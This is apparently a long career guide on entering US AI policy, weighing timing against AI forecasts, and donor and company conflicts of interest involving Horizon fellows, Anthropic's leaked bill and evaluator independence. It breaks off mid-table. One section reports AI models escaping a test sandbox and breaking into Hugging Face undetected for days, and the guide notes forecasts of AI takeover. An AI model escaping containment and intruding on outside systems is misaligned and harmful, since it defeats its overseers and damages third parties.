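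The third is a lawyer in Sacramento who has spent 12 years on product-liability cases and knows almost nothing about AI. TechCongress now considers people with legal experience, but they must still be able to explain technology. Horizon's senior fellowship might suit him later, since Horizon looks for about 12 years' experience and extensive leadership, but he would first need to show some expertise in AI.

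A lawyer moving into AI policy could start with the legal analysis he already does well. To enforce SB 53, the California attorney general's lawyers have to work out whether a company has followed its own safety framework. Over a few months of evenings, he could compare one company's framework with what the law requires and publish the result. The Career Accelerator would fit around his job. The three-month fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is more intensive and is open to lawyers changing fields. It paid senior fellows $22,000 in 2026, probably much less than he earns now.

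His best first job may be in the attorney general's office. He could apply without finishing a fellowship, and he wouldn't need a security clearance or have to move to Washington. The office can find other good litigators, so his advantage would be having read the safety frameworks and knowing which promises a court could enforce. If Congress overrode SB 53, he would lose part of that advantage, but he could take the same knowledge to whoever enforced the federal law.

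## Timing: preparing for later or acting now

The engineer, the economist and the lawyer must each decide how long to prepare before they try to influence anything. More preparation should get them better jobs, but governments may make the most important decisions about AI before these three are ready.

### Career capital and policy windows

80,000 Hours' *Career capital* counts money as career capital, along with the skills, contacts and credentials that make later jobs more influential. *Our new series on building skills*, also from 80,000 Hours, adds character to the list and calls savings "runway", since someone with savings can take a badly paid fellowship or wait for a better job. Like other investments, career capital brings its benefits over time. The *Career capital* entry on an effective altruism forum says its value is roughly proportional to the time left in a career, so a student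 gains more from it than an official close to retirement.

A policy window is a short period in which a policy that was stuck can pass. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on his interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. Kingdon argued that three things happen more or less separately: officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work on proposals, and the political mood and the people in power change. A window opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. It closes when attention moves on, the people in power change, or nobody has a proposal ready.

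On this account, the proposal usually exists before the crisis, and somebody who has been promoting it for years attaches it to the new problem. People already in place therefore have a large advantage, because they have a draft, they know which committee to take it to, and the aides there trust them. 80,000 Hours gives the example of COVID-19, which very quickly turned long-time biosecurity specialists into sought-after advisers. Anyone who started studying pandemics in March 2020 was too late to influence the first decisions.

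A common objection is that people can identify a policy window only afterwards, because they judge whether the moment was favourable by whether the law passed. The standard examples are also mostly successes. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but many other shocks led to no law, and career guides rarely mention those.

### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

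In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain them. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) reports that they combined several software flaws to break into Hugging Face and went undetected for days. They also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal.

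Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on reporting such incidents just under four weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days after the disclosure, Moran and Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day, seven weeks after publishing a draft. The sponsors moved so quickly that they had almost certainly done much of the work beforehand.

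Some advocates were ready too. The Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network both endorsed Moran's reporting bill in June, as Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports. A month later they backed the kill-switch bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

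The Senate moved later, apparently for a different reason. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and warned that AI companies were racing towards a technology that could kill everyone. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites a Semafor report that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for talks on a safety bill between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. The senators discussed letting the commerce secretary send in government auditors and demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

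Two days after Coxon's announcement, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the break-in, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models' risks. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) notes that Congress did little after an earlier burst of interest in 2024, when a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards.

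Congress passed no AI legislation this time either. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The next day President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and suggested that existing powers were enough. Ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Trahan, then asked their leaders to act on these "warning shots". Johnson instead cancelled that Thursday's votes, so the House left a day early for a break until after the midterms, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

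On 29 September the White House got six technology executives to sign the voluntary safety accord, which Trump called "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He also signed an executive order on vocabulary that day, telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing to suggest that the accord had legal force or that the new task force would enforce it. The task force did later set the end-of-year deadline for hiring outside auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

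California did enact laws in early September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess frontier models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, long before the break-in. OpenAI endorsed them on 9 September, though it had earlier declined to support some of the California bills it now backed. In August it had asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who suspected that tougher rules might also help OpenAI by holding back its competitors.

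Kingdon's account fits these events quite well. Sacramento and Washington both had a recognised problem and proposals ready, but only Sacramento had politicians in charge who wanted to act. But the account would have fitted almost as well if Congress had passed Moran's bill. People with excellent access couldn't tell what would happen. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged Congress to pass something before it adjourned, but three months later it had not done so.

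Perhaps Lehane was wrong, or perhaps the window is still open and Democrats will use it in January. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. Cruz told reporters in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. We can't use the idea of a policy window to tell which explanation is right, so it is a poor guide to when a particular person should be in a particular job.

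It is a better guide to who can act when something happens. The few people who could influence the federal bills in those weeks included aides to the sponsors and the Senate negotiators, and some advocates who already knew them. Anyone who decided to enter policy on the day OpenAI disclosed the break-in would probably still have been applying for fellowships when the Senate talks began.

Coxon's career fits awkwardly with the usual advice about career capital. He had no government job or policy degree, but senators paid attention to him because he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He didn't take part in writing the bill, however. In November the new AI caucus in the House said it would act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, drawing on its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Those contacts will be most useful if members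 make them before the next incident.

### How soon the decisive choices might come

Even in Congress, where strong performers can rise quickly, they may need two or three years to get from an internship to an influential policy job. Some forecasters think the most important decisions about AI could come sooner.

The best-known of them work at the AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Their forecasts have moved a lot since then. At the end of 2025 they pushed their dates back, and the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, put his own forecast at "around 2030" (The Independent, *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*). In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his central date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead,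 2026), published in August, made almost no change.

In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

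The main new evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is important because METR was looking at what happens inside a frontier company, but it is only one estimate about one company.

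In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz is somewhat more cautious, putting the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50%, but not far under. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also describes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's much more alarming view that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. At the other extreme, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, included a decades-long plateau in AI progress among three scenarios he discussed with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026.

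None of these is a forecast of when governments will make their decisive choices, which could come before such a system exists, while there is still time to prevent it, or afterwards, when governments decide who may use it and for what. Someone planning a career has to guess the political timing from a forecast about technology, which adds a lot of uncertainty.

### A fellowship now or a law degree first

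Suppose someone has offers to start either a one-year policy fellowship or a three-year law degree in the summer of 2027. The fellowship would lead to a junior policy job, and the law degree to a more senior post in 2030. The numbers below are invented to show how the choice depends on the forecast.

Give each route a weight for how much influence she would have if the decisive choices came at that time:

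| | Summer 2027 to summer 2030 | After summer 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, then policy jobs | 1 | 2 |
| Law degree, then a senior post | 0 | 4 |

The fellowship route improves to 2 because by 2030 she would have three years' experience. Let *p* be the probability that the decisive choices fall in the first period. Her expected influence is then:

- **Fellowship:** 1 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 − *p*
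- **Law degree:** 0 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*) = 4 − 4*p*

The two are equal when *p* is two thirds. Above that she should take the fellowship, and below it the law degree.

| Forecast | *p* | Fellowship | Law degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Middling | 65% | 1.35 | 1.4 |
| Slow | 30% | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The break-even depends on the weights as much as on the forecast. It would fall to 50% if the post after law school had a weight of 3, and rise to 80% if it had a weight of 6. With a weight of 2, she would have no reason to go to law school, since she could have got equally far by working. She should therefore find out whether the senior jobs she wants require a law degree.

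The break-even also depends on her starting point. If she were fresh out of university and the fellowship route had a weight of only 0.2 in the first three years, the break-even would be 91%, because she would give up very little by studying. A senior official with a lot of influence would give up much more. Todd similarly says that a new graduate and a senior official shouldn't time their careers in the same way, because their leverage is so different.

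A very fast forecast can favour the degree. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the decisive choices come before summer 2027, a 25% chance that they come in the three years after that, and a 25% chance that they come later. The first 50% adds nothing to either score, because neither option can affect choices made before it starts. The fellowship therefore scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2, or 0.75, while the degree scores 0.25 × 4, or 1, even though there is a 75% chance that the choices come before summer 2030.

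Both scores are low, so someone who believes that forecast should look for something useful to do before the summer. ethanelasky suggests reading one of the AI bills, writing a memo of up to three pages and taking it to the aide who covers technology for one's representative. He estimates this takes several hours. Someone could do this and still go to law school afterward.

The calculation leaves out the value of being able to change plans. If the law school let her defer her place, she could take the fellowship and look at the forecasts again in 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved by years within twelve months, so another year of evidence could easily change her answer. The calculation also assumes that human lawyers will be as useful in 2030 as they are now, and that assumption is least likely to hold in the fast scenarios.

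### How 80,000 Hours has changed its advice

80,000 Hours used to think that AI timelines should make little difference to such choices. In its series on skills, it advised that whether to do a PhD in machine learning did not depend much on timelines, because neglecting career capital could lower a person's long-term impact for only a small short-term gain. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on the transition to artificial general intelligence, and acknowledged that people with different timelines might disagree.

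80,000 Hours' current guide to US policy recommends shorter or part-time master's degrees over law degrees and PhDs for people who expect the most important decisions to come within three to five years. It generally advises against PhDs for policy careers, since they can take more than six years, but makes exceptions for people who have already started one or who want certain executive branch jobs. 80,000 Hours now gives timelines much more weight than it did in its older advice, though this isn't a complete reversal because that advice was about technical PhDs.

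Advice on early specialisation has gone back and forth. 80,000 Hours once recommended that people unsure what to do build flexible career capital, which is useful in many kinds of job, but later put less emphasis on it. The policy guide again warns beginners against "tunnel vision" about AI jobs, and says an internship answering phones in Congress may be worth more than a job with AI in the title. But it tells people with short timelines to specialise in AI earlier.

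According to the guide, some preparation is still often worthwhile unless a person is highly confident in very short timelines, such as a fair chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027. The AI Futures forecasters now expect something close to that, but their forecast has changed so often that it may not warrant high confidence. 80,000 Hours adds that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy, which is a reason to apply for jobs before feeling ready.

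### Why preparation may still pay

Forecasts can move later, as the AI Futures Project's did in 2025. Governments or companies may also deliberately slow AI down, though the November forecast explicitly assumes they won't do so substantially. If people now working in policy succeed in slowing development, a recent law graduate will have more time to be useful. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it takes too long to work should the crucial events come in 2027, but also if it has no fallback should they come later.

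Laws also take years to carry out. California has until 1 January 2028 to designate the organisations that will assess frontier models, and until 1 January 2029 to set up its register of auditors. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in the summer of 2027, most of its requirements would take effect in early 2029, after an 18-month delay. Officials would still have to write the standards, and companies might challenge them in court. Someone who started law school in 2027 would miss the drafting, but could graduate in time to work on some of the first lawsuits.

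That is a good argument for the degree only if the rules still matter by then. If AI systems can replace the best researchers in 2027, a standard that takes effect in 2029 may come after the developments it was meant to control.

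## Who pays and whom you serve: conflicts of interest

Many of the quickest ways into AI policy depend on donors' money, and some of the best-paid policy jobs are at AI companies. Critics often say that people who take either route have a conflict of interest. They may mean any of three things:

- **A financial conflict:** someone could gain or lose money from a decision they help make. An aide who owns shares in Anthropic has one when she works on a bill about frontier models.
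- **A funder's agenda:** a donor wants certain policies and pays people who are likely to support them. The donor may not make any money from this.
- **A personal conviction:** someone would argue for the same policy whoever paid their salary.

Selling shares ends a financial conflict but does nothing about a funder's agenda. Disclosing the funding helps with that, because the people getting the advice can take its source into account. Critics and defenders of donor-funded policy work often argue about different things, because the critics object to an agenda and the defenders deny a financial conflict. Personal convictions are normal in politics, but an unelected aide can misuse the job by acting on them without the boss's knowledge.

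### The Politico investigation

In October 2023 the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, using money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

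Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied mainly on three senators for AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, and Blumenthal had a fellow who came to his office straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce Committees.

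Open Philanthropy also funded the think tanks that advised these offices. In 2021 it gave CSET $42 million, on top of its launch grant. In the spring of 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, to spend as RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, saw fit. That April, RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed outside policy groups a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional aides. He asked the groups to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because the proposal wasn't final.

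Politico then traced links to the companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board, and Matheny had just joined the trust that helps oversee the company. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

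The four main critics objected to different things. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract legislators from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. She also thought licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He worried that Congress would act on AI only once, without knowing who had paid for the advice it was getting.

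Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group POGO, said fellows shouldn't draft laws on subjects their backers might have a stake in. He described the arrangement as the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a seemingly independent foundation.

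Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that the fellowship didn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. He didn't answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had taken no active part in choosing or placing fellows, that it had received no shares for its grant to OpenAI, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy.

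These replies deal fairly well with the suspicion that somebody was getting rich, but they do less to answer Skaggs and Venkatasubramanian, who were mainly worried about hidden influence. In an August 2022 document that Politico also found, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. But a donor doesn't need to screen candidates if the people most attracted to the programme already share the donor's views.

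Raji's argument about licensing depends on the details of the rule. Levine said that rules for frontier models would put costs on the richest companies and spare smaller ones. The July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) fits that description because it would require a developer to hire a licensed evaluator only if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman had called for it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

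### What came out later

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made the same criticism two years later, using chip export controls as its main example. According to her profile on Horizon's website, one fellow had supported export controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government.

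Senator Jim Banks's office had a Horizon fellow while it was writing letters about Nvidia's dealings with China, before he introduced the GAIN AI Act. The office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The article doesn't show that a fellow changed a senator's mind, and Banks had plenty of his own reasons to be tough on China. But outsiders can't rule it out, and the office's silence adds to the suspicion.

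Horizon's fellows are also less uniform than the criticism suggests. The Washington Examiner counted nine who had gone to Republican offices and six who had gone to Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays arguing against apocalyptic views of AI. Horizon said its donors also came from across the political spectrum.

More has come out about Horizon's funding since 2023, when neither Zwetsloot nor Levine would give a full figure. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million that year. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation has given millions more, but it passes on money from many rich donors, so the public can't tell from its name whose money it was.

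The bigger change is in the value of Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes reports that the couple moved a stake, which could be as much as 0.8% of the company, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving itself.

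In September 2026, newsletter writer Kevin Bass used these facts to make a much more serious accusation. He claimed that Anthropic was using fear of AI to raise the value of these shares, which then paid for METR, the nonprofit that evaluates its models. His post drew nearly five million views. Protos did not check his claims. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models for testing.

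Putting shares in a foundation removes the owner's personal gain, but not every financial interest. If Anthropic's value doubles, a foundation that holds its shares has more to give away, and groups that depend on its grants may benefit. That incentive is weaker than owning the shares, and someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to ignore it. Still, a think-tank researcher funded by such a foundation should tell officials where the money comes from before they find out from a viral post.

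### Serving an elected boss

In 2023 the Senate offices defended their fellows by saying who was in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson told Politico that the senator "is the decider of the policy" and that the fellow always worked under senior staff. That principle is right, but supervision has limits because the boss often relies on the aide to know which choices matter.

Suppose an aide thinks there is a 20% chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The senator she works for thinks the danger is remote and cares mainly about jobs. She can tell him he is wrong, show him the evidence and suggest a witness for a hearing. She can also point out that a rule on reporting AI incidents would help with something he already cares about, such as attacks on local hospitals. She owes him the best arguments on the other side too, including the cost to companies in his state. If he still says no, her job is to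 write the bill he wants.

She is pursuing her own agenda if she leaves out an option because he might choose it, invites only witnesses from her own circle without telling him, or tells another office that he supports a clause he hasn't seen. A useful test is whether she would be comfortable telling him beforehand what she plans to do and why. She can't ask him about every wording choice, but if a definition decides whether the bill covers models that a company uses only internally, she should point it out, even if he would probably have signed without noticing.

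Aides who worry about extinction may be especially tempted to break this rule, because misleading one senator can seem minor if eight billion lives are at stake. But the aide could be wrong about the policy, as the disagreement over chip controls shows, and the senator is the one who answers to voters. One discovered deception could also make other offices unwilling to hire anyone with similar views.

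Donor-funded fellows may also feel loyal to the sponsor that pays them. Beyond what the ethics rules require, they should tell the office who funds the sponsor, and should not share drafts with the sponsor or its allies unless the office agrees.

Civil servants carrying out a lawful policy they dislike don't have to pretend that the evidence supports it. A tester at CAISI whose superiors won't publish a worrying result can object in writing and ask that the objection reach the officials who decide on releases. Leaking the result because it would help the cause is harder to justify, particularly if it is secret or would show attackers how to misuse a model.

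Being told to mislead Congress is a good reason to resign, as is having to do work that one thinks makes a catastrophe more likely, but losing an argument usually isn't. People usually justify staying by saying that their replacement would be worse. That may be true, but they could say the same after every compromise and never leave. Anyone taking a sensitive job could write down at the start what they would refuse to do, and show the list to a friend outside government.

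Someone who resigns over a policy can criticise it publicly without revealing confidential information. Someone who learns of lawbreaking or a concealed danger to the public should report it to an inspector general or the relevant congressional committee without waiting to resign. They should talk to a lawyer first, because whistleblower protection depends on the employer, the information and who receives it.

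### Company lobbying and unelected influence

Zwetsloot defended the fellowships more broadly by arguing that Congress needs technical experts partly so that it isn't "overpowered by corporate lobbying". He hoped that government would one day employ enough of them to make programmes like Horizon unnecessary.

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023). That is about six times Good Ventures' gift to Horizon the following year. The $48.5 million that four AI companies spent in 2025 doesn't show a fall in spending, because it covers a different group of companies. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government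 action* (2026).

Election spending comes on top of this. Meta put $65 million into politics before the 2026 midterms and later took $25 million back, according to a journalist quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

The donors' smaller totals aren't a fair measure of their influence. Large technology companies also lobby on tax, competition and many other subjects. And a fellow works inside the office, while a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting. An aide knows that a Meta lobbyist works for Meta, but may think of the fellow at the next desk simply as a colleague who understands AI.

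The need for expertise also doesn't justify relying on one family's fortune for so much of it, and more donors with different priorities would help. Raji complained in 2023 that people worried about civil rights had nothing like Open Philanthropy's money or organisation. That September, Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a briefing in Congress on the harms of existing AI, but they had no comparable network of fellows.

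The two camps have since moved closer together. In September 2026 Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and Common Cause signed a letter to the Senate with groups such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), described the risks from advanced AI as catastrophic and "plausibly existential", and called for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. At least one of the groups that organised the 2023 briefing evidently no longer thinks that attention to extreme risks has to displace attention to other issues.

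### Policy jobs at AI companies

Companies' policy staff know things most officials don't, such as what an unreleased model can do, what a safety measure costs and which rules the engineers think they can meet. They also get meetings easily. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says the company drafted a bill in 2026 because federal policymakers wanted to see its proposals in that form. CAIP, by contrast, had to hold hundreds of meetings to get a few of its edits accepted.

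In return for this access, policy staff speak for their employer. They can argue internally for a tougher position, but they would soon lose their jobs if they told a senator that the company's bill is too weak. Even talking to outsiders about safety can be risky. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

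People often move between companies and government. Rachel Appleton worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Justice Department before leading federal affairs at Anthropic, where she pressed Congress to require transparency from frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026) reports that she now lobbies for Reflection AI, which lets anyone download and modify its models. Anthropic keeps its models closed, so her two employers have different commercial interests in how the law treats open models, whatever her own views.

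Such moves bring useful knowledge into government, but they can make officials wary of offending a future employer. A company job can also count against someone who wants to return to government, as Collin Burns's removal from CAISI suggests. Anyone planning to return should avoid holding on to company shares and keep a public record of views that aren't just the company's.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

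Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October 2026. The bill is a good test of what a company that talks a lot about catastrophe will ask for when its own business is at stake.

The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court in Washington to stop the release or internal use of a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Companies would hire and pay their own evaluators, who must report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

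*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists the bill's main weaknesses. Evaluators could certify themselves without a licence, and Commerce could never set standards for them or for safe models. The court would owe no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, users and the public, but would not be required to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The bill would also override state frontier laws, including California's SB 53, and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

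Nathan Calvin of Encode thought that passing Anthropic's leaked draft bill would leave people less protected than they already were. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that without licences, evaluators would compete to sell companies the cheapest and least troublesome audit. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes both.

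Bullock also gave the best defence of the weak blocking power. A president who disliked one AI company could abuse a stronger power, and the June directive had given Anthropic reason to fear that. Mowshowitz accepted that this fear probably explained the draft, but he didn't think it excused the draft. He thought Anthropic worried more that the government would enforce rules against it than that the government would be unable to enforce them against everyone.

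Cimino replied that the draft turned the company's June proposals into legal language and left out newer ideas, such as slowing the whole industry. He said the draft would become clearer about what states could still do, and that Anthropic was looking for ways to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. He defended the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion by saying it came from California law. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, so critics can't cite the threshold as a reason to prefer that bill.

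Mowshowitz objected that an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would not have met the threshold, and said such an incident should at least require a report. But Cimino says the draft does require a report when a model breaks out of containment and gets into outside systems. Even the draft's critics welcomed the power to stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

The treatment of state laws is harder to defend. When Anthropic supported SB 53 in September 2025, it said it would prefer federal rules, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports, so replacing the state law wasn't in itself a change of mind. But Anthropic's June framework said Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, a New York politician who wrote the RAISE Act, pointed out that the federal bill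 was weaker than the framework and, in places, than existing state laws.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows what its policy staff argued for before the draft went out. Some of them may have got what they wanted in the sections on containment and internal use, and lost on everything else. But a few days of public criticism were enough to make the company promise changes. Some of that criticism came from Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, so Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares didn't secure the company favourable treatment there.

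### Who should be allowed to evaluate frontier models

Some people in Washington want much stricter rules for evaluators than Anthropic proposed. ethanelasky reports that people involved in drafting described conditions to him that included a ban on money from funders with links to AI companies. They also described a "cooling-off" period that would stop evaluators from hiring people who had recently left a frontier company, even those who owned no shares.

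ethanelasky thinks that such conditions could shut out METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or Goodfire, though not every condition would affect every group. The ban on linked donors might exclude anyone funded by Coefficient Giving, because Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. The people who described these unpublished conditions apparently argued that a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator would make a better evaluator than METR.

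The published text of the July FRONTIER Act is less specific. Evaluators would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, disclose their funding sources, and check their staff and leaders for industry ties. Commerce officials would have 180 days to write the detailed rules, and could decide without a vote in Congress whether a donor's shares or an employee's last job disqualified an evaluator.

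The case for strict rules is stronger than some of the evaluators' supporters admit. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds that the same people and donors recur across the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations. For example, the head of Guidelight, one of the members, previously advised OpenAI, worked at CSET and ran AI grants at Longview Philanthropy. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to stand aside.

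According to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the employment check in the forum's own independence standard doesn't cover jobs that evaluators recently left or offers they are still considering, and the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could in principle leave a company, test its model with money from one of its investors, and negotiate a new job at the company before finishing the report.

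Auditors in other industries have failed in similar ways. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Such incentives can distort an audit without anyone being corrupt. Research on financial auditing finds that they systematically push auditors towards conclusions that management likes.

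The main argument against strict rules is that few people can do the work. Most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A long cooling-off period would exclude many of the people most likely to notice what a company was hiding. ethanelasky adds that a company could avoid blame for a poor evaluation by pointing out that it had used an officially approved firm.

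A ban on linked donors could also make financial conflicts worse. An evaluator that can't take money from philanthropists with AI investments may have to rely on fees from the companies it tests, as a for-profit firm normally would. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) quotes California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan as saying evaluators have told her they must "be careful" because they want companies to let them back in. It also compares the problem to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

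| Rule | Conflict it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
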